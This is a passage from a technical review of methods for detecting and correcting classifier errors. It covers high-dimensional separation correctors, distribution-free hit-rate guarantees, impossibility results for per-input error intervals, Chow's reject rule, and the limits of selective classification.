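This is evidence of generalization, since the corrector was not trained on any of those images. It is weaker evidence for the theory of clustered errors, because the algorithm divided the right answers into ten clusters and kept the errors as one group. The corrector also learned from about 7,200 training errors, so the result does not show that it can learn from one or a few examples. The experiment compared using ten clusters with using one, and does not show that the corrector beats a threshold on the top probability, which was one of its inputs.

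Gorban and colleagues point out that in 20 dimensions, the theorem for single points guarantees that a point can be separated from only 121 others at α = 0.8, far fewer than the tens of thousands of images in the experiment. They suggest that the corrector worked because the data form clusters. They may be right, but a linear classifier trained on thousands of errors can reach 70% without relying on high-dimensional geometry.

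A second experiment used the same method to recognize the missing tenth class, trucks, without retraining the network. Performance stopped improving at about ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 100 components, the system overfitted but did about as well on test images as with ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 components, performance collapsed because each cut required estimating 300 weights from an average of about 170 images. High dimension makes an isolated point easier to cut off, but it also increases the number of examples needed to estimate a cluster's shape.

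Building the ten-cluster corrector for trucks took 1.3 seconds on a laptop that had needed about ten hours to train the network. Gorban and colleagues still don't present the method as a replacement for retraining. They warn that each correction uses up some of the benefit of high dimension and can lower the chance that the next one succeeds. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) adds that correctors could conflict if the system makes too many mistakes. The 2021 paper proposes retraining the base system from time to time on data labelled by the corrected system.

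### Whether real errors form clusters

The older experiments had mixed results. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) concludes that the Fisher cut generalized significantly better than a support vector machine on the Nottingham video. Errors should cluster when the setting is a fixed set of streets. The hand-sign network's errors, however, were mostly unlike one another.

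Other research looks for "error slices", groups of similar cases on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure of a group's coherence based on the geometry of the data, and an algorithm that searches for groups with high error and high coherence. Its benchmark tests and case studies support the view that some errors group together. An owner would also need to know what share of errors falls into such groups, because a corrector built on these groups will miss the rest.

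*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case that language models' errors recur. It argues that no finite list of fixes can cover every possible use of a language model, but that failures within one fixed deployment, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, fall into a small number of recurring kinds. It draws on published error taxonomies, including one that sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two categories account for 86% of failures on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

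They then postulate that the number of kinds discovered grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed:

kinds discovered ≤ *A* + σ ln(failures observed)

At the planning value of σ = 1.85, collecting ten times as many failures would reveal about four more kinds of failure, and collecting 15 times as many would reveal about five more. If this holds, a corrector for the common kinds can be built early, but finding the rare kinds will still take many more failures.

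The named categories are much looser than the clusters in the theorems. The larger of the two HumanEval categories is "AssertionError", which a program typically triggers by running and returning a wrong result. Two programs can return wrong results for different reasons, so their feature vectors need not be close together. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose the categories and that nobody has measured how well the categories match the underlying kinds of failure.

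They also based their value of σ on the final category counts of a few taxonomies, not on a record of how each count grew. The direct test would be to plot the number of distinct kinds of failure against the number of failures sampled from one deployment. They report that nobody had published such a plot for any taxonomy of language-model errors.

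## Guarantees that hold for any data distribution

The owner of a classifier rarely knows whether its errors form clusters, and without that knowledge the separation theorems give little information about a corrector's hit rate. Counting labelled cases gives a more direct estimate. If a corrector flags 264 of 288 errors drawn at random, its true hit rate is probably close to 92%, whatever the feature vectors look like. In 2024, Tyukin and colleagues designed a corrector that uses such counts and proved limits on its hit rate and false-alarm rate. These limits are distribution-free, meaning that they hold for any probability distribution of the data, and they apply in any number of dimensions.

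### Setting the threshold on known errors

The method handles each label that the classifier can predict separately. For the answer "cat", it has four steps:

1. Take labelled cases that nobody used to build the classifier or choose the features. Keep those that the classifier labels "cat", and divide them into right answers and errors.
2. Choose a function that turns a feature vector into one number, with low numbers for suspected errors. A Fisher discriminant will do, but the theorem allows any function chosen without looking at these cases.
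3. Choose a share Δ, such as 0.9. Set the threshold θ at the lowest value for which at least that share of the known errors score θ or less.
4. Flag a new "cat" answer if its score is θ or less.

This corrector catches at least a share Δ of the known errors by construction. New errors may score differently, so the theorem subtracts a margin, ε. With *M*₋ known errors,

hit rate ≥ the maximum over ε of (Δ − ε) × (1 − 2 exp(−2*M*₋ε²))

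Let *F* be the share of the *M*₊ known right answers that the corrector flags. Then

false-alarm rate ≤ the minimum over ε of *F* + ε + 2 exp(−2*M*₊ε²)

The builder can calculate the limit on the hit rate before seeing any scores, because that limit depends only on Δ and the number of known errors. Someone who needs a particular hit rate can therefore calculate the Δ it requires. The builder can calculate the false-alarm limit only after seeing the scores of the correct answers.

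The proof relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which applies to *M* numbers drawn independently from any one distribution. For each value *s*, the share of the sample at or below *s* may differ from the true probability of drawing a number at or below *s*. The probability that this difference exceeds ε for at least one *s* is at most 2 exp(−2*M*ε²).

Tyukin and colleagues apply this to the scores of the known errors. Unless the sample is unlucky, the hit rate, which is the true share of errors that score θ or less, is at least Δ − ε. If the sample is unlucky, the hit rate could be anything, so they count it as zero. Multiplying Δ − ε by the probability that the sample is not unlucky gives a lower limit on the hit rate. For false alarms, they assume that an unlucky sample leads the corrector to flag every right answer.

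Take Δ = 0.9167 and 288 known errors, the figures for one label in their experiment. A margin of 0.05 is too small, because the chance of an unlucky sample could then be as high as 47%, and the guaranteed hit rate is only 0.46. A margin of 0.15 makes an unlucky sample almost impossible but gives up too much, leaving 0.77. The best margin is about 0.095:

(0.9167 − 0.095) × (1 − 0.011) ≈ 0.81

So a corrector that catches 92% of the known errors has a guaranteed hit rate of 81%.

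That 81% is an average over the samples of known errors the builder might have drawn. For the one corrector actually built, the same inequality gives a hit rate of at least 84% with 95% confidence. The false-alarm limit contains *F*, which varies from sample to sample, so an unlucky sample can make the limit too low.

### A tighter limit from ranks

A simpler argument gives a much better average. If the new error's score and the 288 known ones come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 289. The corrector catches the error if its score is among the lowest 264, which has a probability of at least 264/289, or about 91%. Conformal prediction, a family of distribution-free methods, uses the same reasoning about ranks.

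The gap between the two guarantees is widest when known errors are scarce. For Δ = 0.9:

| Known errors | Guaranteed hit rate, DKW | Guaranteed hit rate, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Tyukin and colleagues point out that nobody can improve the DKW inequality without extra information about the distribution. But the inequality covers every threshold, and the corrector uses only one. The wider coverage is worth the looser bound if the builder wants to choose Δ after looking at the scores. If the builder fixes Δ in advance, the rank argument is better.

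### The pottery experiment

Tyukin and colleagues tested their corrector on photographs of sherds, broken pieces of Roman pottery. The base classifier, an InceptionV3 network, assigned each sherd to one of five vessel forms (Dr27, Dr33, Dr35, Dr37 and Dr38). Only 639 of the 35,255 real photographs showed Dr35 and only 742 showed Dr38, so the team trained the network on 80,640 synthetic images of each form before training it on the real ones.

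The network's accuracy was about 42% on 887 test images, and it labelled 569 of them Dr37 although only 182 really were. To build the corrector, the team used another 3,540 images, of which the network misclassified 2,012. For each predicted form, they computed a Fisher discriminant from hidden-layer activity and set a threshold as described above.

These are the results on the test images. The last two columns give the share of errors that the corrector accepted and the theorem's upper limit on that share:

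| Predicted form | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Flagged | Errors missed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr27 | 38 | 9 | 160 | 12% | 19% |
| Dr33 | 11 | 5 | 15 | 31% | 43% |
| Dr35 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 58% | 39% |
| Dr37 | 15 | 17 | 537 | 4% | 9% |
| Dr38 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 73% | 46% |
| All | 108 | 49 | 730 | about 10% | |

The corrector accepted only 157 of the 887 answers, a coverage of 18%. Accuracy on the accepted answers was 69%, up from 42% on all answers. The corrector flagged about 90% of the wrong answers, but also about 71% of the right ones.

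Simply rejecting every "Dr37" answer and accepting everything else would come close to the corrector's accuracy. Calculations from the published tables put the accuracy of this rule at about 63% with a coverage of 36%, which is twice as many answers as the corrector accepts, at an accuracy six percentage points lower. Much of the corrector's benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting one badly overused label.

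The corrector helped on Dr37, raising the share of accepted "Dr37" answers that were right from about 30% to 47%. Tyukin and colleagues report that performance got worse, but they compare the 47% with the uncorrected network's recall, the share of real Dr37 sherds it identified correctly. That recall was very high because the network labeled so many sherds "Dr37".

### Why two forms exceeded the limit

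For Dr35 and Dr38, the corrector missed a larger share of errors than the theorem's limit. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to small numbers, since the test contained only 12 errors labelled Dr35 and 15 labelled Dr38. That could explain Dr35, because if the true share of missed errors were exactly at the 39% limit, seven or more misses out of 12 would happen about 14% of the time. The explanation is less convincing for Dr38, where 11 or more misses out of 15 would happen about 3% of the time.

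The false-alarm limit, which the paper does not tabulate, also failed for one form. Given the counts on the corrector's training images, the theorem implies that the corrector should accept at least 14% of correct "Dr37" answers. It accepted 9% (15 of about 174, which is not a small sample).

A more likely cause is the projection, the function that turns each feature vector into a score. The theorem requires the builder to choose it without using the cases that set the threshold. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same labelled images for both because they had so few. They chose Fisher discriminants partly because these are numerically stable, which they hoped would limit the effect of reusing the images.

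A projection fitted to a few dozen errors separates those errors from the correct answers better than it separates new errors. For Dr38, with 45 known errors, the share of missed errors rose from 40% on the training images to 73% on the test images. For Dr37, with 1,562 known errors, the share barely changed. Dr33 is an exception, since it had only 53 known errors but did slightly better on the test images.

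The test images also had a different mix of forms. Dr35 made up 9% of the images used to build the corrector but 16% of the test images, so the two sets do not look like samples from one distribution.

The training results are also inconsistent. For Dr38, Δ was 0.7778, so the corrector should have accepted at most 10 of the 45 errors used to set its threshold, but the published table shows 18. For Dr33, it should have accepted 11, but the table shows 19. Either the thresholds or the counts must differ from the description.

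Fitting the projection on half of the known errors and setting the threshold on the other half would satisfy the theorem's assumption but weaken its limit. For Dr38, using 22 errors instead of 45 would lower the guaranteed hit rate from about 55% to 47%. The same split would leave the rank argument's limit almost unchanged, so the rank argument suits small datasets much better.

### Language models and changing class frequencies

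*Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, adds an experiment in which correctors moderate the responses of large language models without retraining or fine-tuning the models. The proof applies to these responses as well as to images because it requires only a score for each response, a mark of right or wrong, and cases drawn independently from one distribution.

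Those conditions are harder to meet with text. Open-ended answers are hard to mark, and each mistaken mark can shift the threshold. Responses from the same conversation are not independent, so 300 of them may carry much less information than 300 from separate conversations. The journal version also describes its target as "random AI errors", which excludes errors an attacker selects.

According to the journal version, its bounds remain usable when class frequencies change. In the pottery example, if a new excavation turns up far more Dr33 than before but sherds of each form look the same as before, the false-alarm limit for "Dr27" answers still holds, because it concerns only real Dr27 sherds. But the wrong "Dr27" answers come from a mixture of the other four forms, so a change in that mixture can change the hit rate.

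With only two labels, all the errors that share a predicted label come from a single true class, so both limits still hold. With more labels, the builder could calculate a separate limit for each pair of predicted and true labels. That takes more data than the pottery team had, since it would divide the 45 errors labelled Dr38 among four true forms.

Class frequencies also matter when combining the limits into one overall hit rate. The conference paper's formula weights each label's limit by the probability that the true label is something else. With five labels, those weights add up to 4, so the formula can return a hit rate above 100%. Each limit should be weighted by the share of all errors that carry that predicted label. With those weights, the five pottery limits combine into a guaranteed hit rate of about 87%, and the corrector achieved 90% on the test images. The forms that violated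 their limits accounted for only 27 of roughly 513 test errors.

### No narrow interval for a single input

All these limits describe averages over groups of answers. A user who has just received an answer would rather know the error probability at that exact input, ideally with an interval around the estimate that narrows as the owner collects more data.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that distribution-free methods cannot, in general, give arbitrarily narrow intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome given a feature vector. For a corrector, the outcome is whether the base classifier is wrong. The method receives *n* labelled cases and a new input, and returns an interval that must contain the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, whatever the distribution. This requirement is mild because the 90% is an average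 over new inputs, so the method may do badly on some kinds of input. Even so, the intervals must have a minimum average width that does not depend on *n*.

Two very different situations can produce the same data. In one, the classifier has a 20% chance of being wrong on every input. In the other, it is always wrong on a fifth of the inputs and always right on the rest, with the two kinds scattered so finely that no pattern separates them. If no input occurs twice, a list of labelled cases looks the same in both situations, however long it is.

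The true error probability is 20% at every input in the first world, but either 0 or 1 at each input in the second. A method that works in the second world must give intervals that usually contain the correct value. Because the method cannot distinguish the two worlds, its intervals must be equally wide in the first. Barber proved that any valid interval for the probability must also contain the outcome, 0 for a right answer or 1 for a wrong one, at least 90% of the time.

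When the error probability is the same at every input, an exact formula gives the smallest possible average width. Write *t* for the error probability, up to one half, and α for the permitted failure rate, which is 0.1 for 90% intervals. The width is at least

1 − α/(2*t*) if α is less than *t*

*t*/(2α) if α is between *t* and one half

| Error probability at every input | Minimum width, 90% intervals | Minimum width, 95% intervals |
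|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The best 90% interval for an error probability of 20% always starts at 0. Half the time it ends at 1, and otherwise it ends at a point chosen at random between 0 and 1. It contains the true value of 0.2 exactly 90% of the time, but its average width is 0.75, so it is not very informative.

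Better algorithms cannot overcome this limit. Barber also constructed a distribution-free method whose intervals approach the minimum average width as the data grow, provided that its estimate of the error probability becomes accurate. Even if that estimate is excellent, the method cannot certify it without an assumption about the distribution.

The theorem leaves some cases open. If exactly the same input recurs, as when thousands of people send a service the same question, the owner can count the errors on that input alone. The minimum width also shrinks towards zero when the true error probability is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere.

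### Why smoothness seldom helps

The two-worlds argument depends on an implausible world in which neighbouring inputs have unrelated outcomes. Statisticians usually exclude such worlds by assuming that the probability is smooth, meaning that it changes gradually as the input changes. The owner can then learn about a new input from others nearby.

For an error probability, this assumption usually fails in one particular place. Sammut (2025), in *Towards Failure Detection With Statistical Guarantees*, a workshop talk on research supervised by Pablo Piantanida, Yann Chevaleyre and Rafael Pinot, gives a theorem for classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1. Let *p* be the probability that the true label is 1 at some input. Where the classifier answers 0, its error probability is *p*. Where it answers 1, its error probability is 1 − *p*. At the boundary between the two regions, the error probability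 therefore jumps by

|1 − 2*p*|

The jump disappears only where *p* is one half, which is where the Bayes classifier, the best one possible if the true probabilities were known, switches labels. So the error probability is continuous only if the base classifier has the same boundary as the Bayes classifier, in which case there would be little to correct.

Sammut illustrates this with two bell curves, one centred on −1 for label 0 and the other on +1 for label 1, and a classifier that switches at 0.5. If the labels are equally common and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes classifier switches at 0. At 0.5, the true label is 1 with a probability of 73%. The base classifier is therefore wrong 73% of the time just below 0.5, where it answers 0, and 27% of the time just above, where it answers 1.

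The jump rules out the simplest smoothness assumption, but not every version. The owner can see which label the classifier gives, and so knows where the jump is. Sammut's theorem also shows that, within each region, the error probability is as smooth as the underlying label probability. The owner could therefore compare a new input with only those neighbours that received the same label.

High dimension is the bigger obstacle to that approach. Barber cites a standard result for nearest-neighbour estimates, which average the outcomes of the closest known cases. If the probability cannot change faster than some fixed rate, the typical error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to *n* raised to the power −1/(2 + *d*), where *d* is the dimension of the data. Halving the error in 14 dimensions, about the effective dimension of the face photographs that Gorban and colleagues measured, would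 take 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many labelled cases. The owner would also have to assume how smooth the probability is, and the interval would be invalid if it was less smooth than assumed.

### Bounding the error rate of a cell

Sammut's remedy is to ask a coarser question. A fixed rule sorts all possible inputs into a finite number of cells, and the owner estimates the average error probability in each. If *N* labelled cases fall in a cell and the classifier gets a share *q* of them wrong, the interval is

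*q* ± √( ln(2/α) / (2*N*) )

cut off at 0 and 1. An empty cell gets the whole range from 0 to 1. For any distribution, the interval contains the cell's true error rate with probability at least 1 − α, and it narrows in proportion to 1/√*N*.

Suppose a cell contains 400 labelled cases, of which 20 are errors, so the estimated error rate is 5%. For 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69, so the margin is √(3.69/800), or 6.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0 to 11.8%. Shrinking the margin to one point would take about 18,400 labelled cases in that cell alone.

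The formula gives an unnecessarily wide range when errors are rare, because it allows for the much larger random variation of a 50% error rate. An exact binomial calculation, which is also distribution-free, gives 3.1% to 7.6% for the same 20 errors in 400 cases. The choice of formula can determine whether a guarantee is possible. With 250 cases and no errors, Sammut's formula gives an upper limit of 8.6%, while the 3/*n* rule gives 1.2%. But a tighter formula can't make up for a weak score. Gogulapati found that detectors using feature distance could not certify an accepted error rate below 5% from 250 images.

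The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately, so with 20 cells, up to one interval could be wrong on average. To have 95% confidence that all 20 intervals hold at the same time, the owner can replace α with α/20, which widens the margin in the example from 6.8 to 9.1 points.

Choosing the cells involves a compromise between detail and precision. A single cell containing every input gives a narrow interval around the classifier's overall error rate, but this doesn't help decide which answers to flag. Thousands of tiny cells describe the inputs in more detail, but each has too few cases for a useful interval. Even a narrow interval describes only the cell's average error rate. In a cell with a 5% error rate, every input might have a 5% risk of error, or 90% of the inputs might have no risk and the other 10% a 50% risk.

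Sammut turns the intervals into a corrector by flagging every cell whose upper limit reaches a chosen tolerance, τ. If a cell's true error rate is τ or more, the corrector flags it with probability at least 1 − α. The corrector has no similar guarantee about false alarms. At a tolerance of 10%, it would flag the cell with 20 errors in 400 cases, because the cell's upper limit is 11.8%, although the exact binomial interval would justify accepting it. It would also flag any cell with fewer than 185 labelled cases, even if the classifier got every one right.

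### Comparison with DOCTOR

In the experiments, Sammut built the cells from the classifier's output probabilities. He sorted each list of probabilities from highest to lowest, so that the cells don't depend on which label came first, and grouped similar lists with a Gaussian mixture model, a standard clustering method. He formed the cells on one set of data and estimated their error rates on another, as the theorem requires.

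On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a vision transformer was wrong about 20% of the time. One cell had an error rate between 0 and 1.3%, and another between 38.8% and 84.6%. These intervals don't overlap, so the cells separate safe answers from risky ones. The second interval is very wide, and if Sammut used 95% confidence, it is based on only about 35 images.

Piantanida is also one of the researchers behind DOCTOR, the score that Granese and colleagues compute from the same output probabilities. Sammut compared the two methods on six combinations of dataset and network. AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the accepted error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better:

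| Dataset and network | AUROC, cells | AUROC, DOCTOR | AURC, cells | AURC, DOCTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 84.8 | 86.0 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny-16 | 84.6 | 86.5 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base-16 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 39.0 |

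DOCTOR has the higher AUROC in every comparison, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Some loss is expected because the cell method gives every input in a cell the same score, so it cannot rank them. On AURC, the cell method does as well or better. Sammut calls it competitive with existing scores, and the figures support that. These figures measure only how well each method ranks answers, not whether the intervals contain the true error rates as often as they should.

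An owner can combine the two methods. The theorem holds for any rule for forming cells, provided the owner fixes the rule before looking at the data used for the intervals. Cutting DOCTOR's score, or the plain top probability, into ten bands would give ten cells with the same guarantee, and the owner could still use the original score to rank answers within each band.

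## How far the best possible error detector can go

No real corrector could outperform one that knew the true error probability at every input, though Barber's theorem means that no owner can certify such knowledge in general.

The best rule in this ideal setting is to flag the cases with the highest error probability. If a rule accepts a case with a 30% risk of error and flags one with a 10% risk, swapping the two catches 0.2 more errors on average and raises 0.2 fewer false alarms, with coverage unchanged. Any rule can be improved by such a swap unless it already flags cases in order of risk.

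C.-K. Chow, who first derived this rule in 1957, worked out its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow's classifier always gives the most probable label. A fixed base classifier may not, so its corrector has to use the error probability of the label actually given. Costs determine the threshold, *t*:

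*t* = (cost of a flag − cost of a right answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer)

If a right answer costs nothing, a human check costs $1 and an error costs $20, the corrector should flag every answer with an error probability above 5%.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, leads to the same rule. It concerns the ratio between how common a feature vector is among wrong answers and how common it is among right ones. For any permitted false-alarm rate, flagging the cases with the highest ratios gives the highest possible hit rate. If *r* is the error probability at an input and *e* the overall error rate, then

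ratio = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *e*)/*e*

The ratio rises with *r*, so both rules flag cases in the same order. Granese and colleagues start from this ideal detector and present DOCTOR as a practical approximation to it.

### Three groups of cases

Suppose a corrector can tell only which of three groups a case belongs to, but knows each group's error rate exactly (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Wrong answers | Right answers |
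|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 1% | 8 | 792 |
| B | 150 | 20% | 30 | 120 |
| C | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 | 937 |

The best rule flags group C first, then B, then A:

| Groups flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.3% |
| C | 40% | 3% | 95% | 4% |
| B and C | 87% | 15% | 80% | 1% |

No rule based on the group alone can lower that 1%. Flagging half of group A at random would remove about four of its eight errors, but also half of its correct answers, so the error rate among the rest would stay the same. The corrector's AUROC is 0.88 on this hard data, even though its error probabilities are all exact. A mediocre corrector could reach the same AUROC on easier data.

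Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give an upper limit on the share of answers the best rule flags, which is *e*/*t* in the notation used here. With an error rate of 1% and a threshold of 10%, for example, the rule flags at most a tenth of all answers.

Less accurate classifiers can need far more flags. Chow's main example has two labels whose inputs follow bell curves of equal width. For the two curves in Sammut's example, the Bayes classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. With *t* at 10%, the best corrector flags every input within 1.1 of the point where that classifier switches labels. It catches 89% of the errors but also flags 45% of the right answers. It accepts only 48% of all cases, and 3.7% of those answers are still wrong.

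### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow also showed that someone who knows the true probabilities can calculate the classifier's error rate without any labelled cases. Near a threshold of *t*, each extra flag catches *t* errors on average, so at a threshold of 5%, catching one more error takes about 20 more flags. Adding up the errors caught across all thresholds gives the classifier's error rate from the flagging rates alone.

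This shortcut can mislead when the probabilities are estimated. In a 1972 paper in the same volume, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried it on normal distributions with estimated parameters and found that it underestimated the actual error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities also make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

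Separate thresholds can make sense even with perfect probabilities, because the accepted error rate can be low overall but high in a rare class. Suppose a medical classifier's accepted answers cover 980 healthy people and 20 ill ones, and its only errors are on ten of the ill people. The accepted error rate is 1%, but half of the ill people get a wrong answer. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) therefore limits the accepted error rate within each true class. Chow's rule is optimal for the pooled rate but does not limit the rate within each class.

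### The limit set by the features

In the three-group example, the corrector falls short because the group is all it knows about a case. For any set of features, the total variation distance measures how well they can separate wrong answers from right ones:

distance = ½ Σ |share of wrong answers at *x* − share of right answers at *x*|

The sum runs over all possible feature vectors *x*, and becomes an integral for continuous features. The distance is 0 if right and wrong answers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. For every corrector that uses these features,

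hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ distance

Each feature vector that a corrector flags adds its share of the wrong answers to the hit rate and its share of the right answers to the false-alarm rate. The difference between the two rates is therefore largest when the corrector flags exactly those vectors that are more common among wrong answers than among right ones. Granese and colleagues prove that no detector can exceed this difference and that the ideal detector reaches it by flagging every vector whose error probability is above the overall error rate. In the example, the ideal detector flags B and C, for a difference of 0.72.

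Discarding features can never increase the distance, because a corrector with all the features can use any rule that works with fewer. If the corrector could not tell A from B, the limit would fall from 0.72 to 0.37. If it could not tell B from C, the limit would stay at 0.72, and the best AUROC would fall only from 0.88 to 0.86.

The same inequality applies to software that detects AI-written text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains that a detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than the distance between human and AI writing, so every detector gets worse as the two become more alike. A corrector has the same difficulty if a classifier's mistakes resemble its correct answers.

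### What output probabilities can reveal

A network computes its hidden activity from the input, then its output probabilities from that activity. Each step can lose information about whether the answer is right, but cannot add any. If an image network gives a cat and a fox exactly the same probabilities and labels both as cats, a corrector that reads only those probabilities must accept both or flag both, unless it decides at random.

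Granese and colleagues also prove limits on how far the true error probability can stray from what the output suggests. Let *g* be the sum of the squared output probabilities, and let *K* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true label probabilities and the stated ones. Then

1 − √*g* − 2√(2*K*) ≤ error probability ≤ 1 − *g* + 2√(2*K*)

Suppose a two-label classifier gives its answer a probability of 94.7%. If that probability is correct, *K* is zero and the limits are 5% and 10%. If the true probability is 91%, *K* is only about 0.011, but the limits widen to 0% and 40%. The guarantee is therefore weak unless the output probabilities are almost exactly right, and the classifier's owner cannot observe *K*.

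In practice, how much a corrector loses by reading only outputs depends on how fully it uses them. On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues first got a gain of 0.060 from hidden states. The gain fell to 0.039 when they let the output-side detector read the full text of the response, so some of what the hidden states seemed to add was already in the text. Both figures come from logistic regression on two small models, Llama and Qwen, so they don't set an upper limit on the information in the hidden states.

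### When outside information helps

A classifier cannot distinguish situations that produce identical features, however much computation it uses. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) derives the resulting limit for software that diagnoses pupils' misconceptions in algebra, where several faulty rules can lead to the same wrong answer. If the most likely explanation of an answer has probability π, every classifier that sees only that answer is wrong at least 1 − π of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pupil slipped, and three faulty rules share the other 90% equally. Then π is 30%, and even the best diagnosis is wrong 70% of the time. A second question to which the three rules give different answers could reveal which explanation is correct.

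A corrector can gain information by asking the base model more questions. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a language model's written reasoning and finds that two thirds of the model's failures contain no false equation. In these cases, the model calculates correctly but does the wrong calculation for the problem. Checking the reasoning for internal contradictions cannot catch most of these failures. The paper instead treats the reasoning as a small program and tests whether it predicts the model's behaviour when the problem changes. This catches some of the failures without a reference solution. The two-thirds figure comes from a single model and would be lower for a model that makes more arithmetic mistakes.

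Such tests also have blind spots. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) checks chart-reading models by editing a chart and comparing the readings before and after. Suppose a model doubles the height of every bar. If the check swaps two bars, the model's readings swap too, just as correct readings would, so the check misses the error. An edit exposes an error only if the result depends on which of the two is applied first. This theorem holds for any mix of errors, and implies that asking the same question again reveals nothing. However, it assumes that the model makes the same error both times. Language models often give different answers to a repeated question, and that variation can help reveal an error.

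A second model can help if its mistakes are different. Suppose two models judge whether statements are true, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The corrector accepts only the judgments on which they agree:

| Statements both models get wrong | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 20% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that models that agree can still share substantial error. Independent errors would produce about half of the false agreement it measured. Without labelled cases, the owner cannot tell how much shared error remains, since two models that are both right look the same as two that make the same mistake. The tests used statements from fixed datasets, but according to the paper, errors may overlap more on text that a model has written itself.

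Some errors can't be detected without knowing the facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes cases in which a language model is confident and consistent about a false association, and concludes that the most direct way to detect them is to compare the output with external evidence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) asked five language models to find 346 planted errors in numerical data. Llama-3-70B caught 51% and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five, caught 87%. The paper attributes the remaining misses to a structural limit, because a checker without the true data can't tell a wrong number of a plausible size from a right one. This explanation is convincing for some of the errors, but the experiment doesn't show that the limit is near 87%. The wide spread between models suggests that many misses came from weak checkers, and stronger models have appeared since.

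### Dividing up the gap to a perfect selector

A perfect selector would know which answers are right, and not just how likely each one is to be right. It would accept every right answer before any wrong one. At coverage *c*, its accuracy on accepted answers would be 100% if *c* is at most 1 − *e*, and (1 − *e*)/*c* otherwise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between this accuracy and a real system's accuracy the selective classification gap. They give an upper limit with four main terms:

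gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error + sampling error

For two labels, let *p* be the probability that the true label is 1 and *r* the error probability of the base classifier's answer. The terms are then:

- label noise: the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) over the accepted cases, which is the error rate that the Bayes classifier would have on them
- approximation error: the average of *r* − min(*p*, 1 − *p*) over the same cases, which is the base classifier's extra error
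- ranking error: the average of *r* over the accepted cases, minus its average over an equally large set of the safest cases
- sampling error: a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of test cases and δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails

The approximation term here differs from the published one, which is zero wherever the classifier answers 1, even if it should have answered 0. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 40% everywhere and the classifier always answers 1. At low coverage the gap is 60 percentage points, which exceeds the published limit because the published terms for noise, approximation and ranking add up to only 40. With the approximation term defined as above, the three terms add up to 60.

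Even then, the formula is better as a list of causes than as a budget. Label noise and approximation error add up to the accepted error rate, which is already at least as large as the gap, so adding the ranking error overstates the total. An exact split has only two parts:

gap = (perfect selector − best ranking by error probability) + ranking error

In the three-group example at 95% coverage, the perfect selector reaches 98.6% accuracy. The best ranking flags group C and reaches 96.0%. A corrector that instead flagged 50 cases from group B would reach 94.4%, 4.2 points below the perfect selector. A better ranking could recover 1.6 of those points. Recovering the other 2.6 would take more informative features or a better base classifier, and neither would be enough where the label itself is uncertain.

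That uncertainty is hard to measure. One approach is to have several people label each case and count their disagreements. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for 28 emotions in text. It estimates that unavoidable error ranges from at least 0.3% for grief to at least 21.8% for "neutral", but its estimate of the highest possible accuracy depends on the statistical method. With only a few annotators per text, real ambiguity is hard to separate from chance disagreement.

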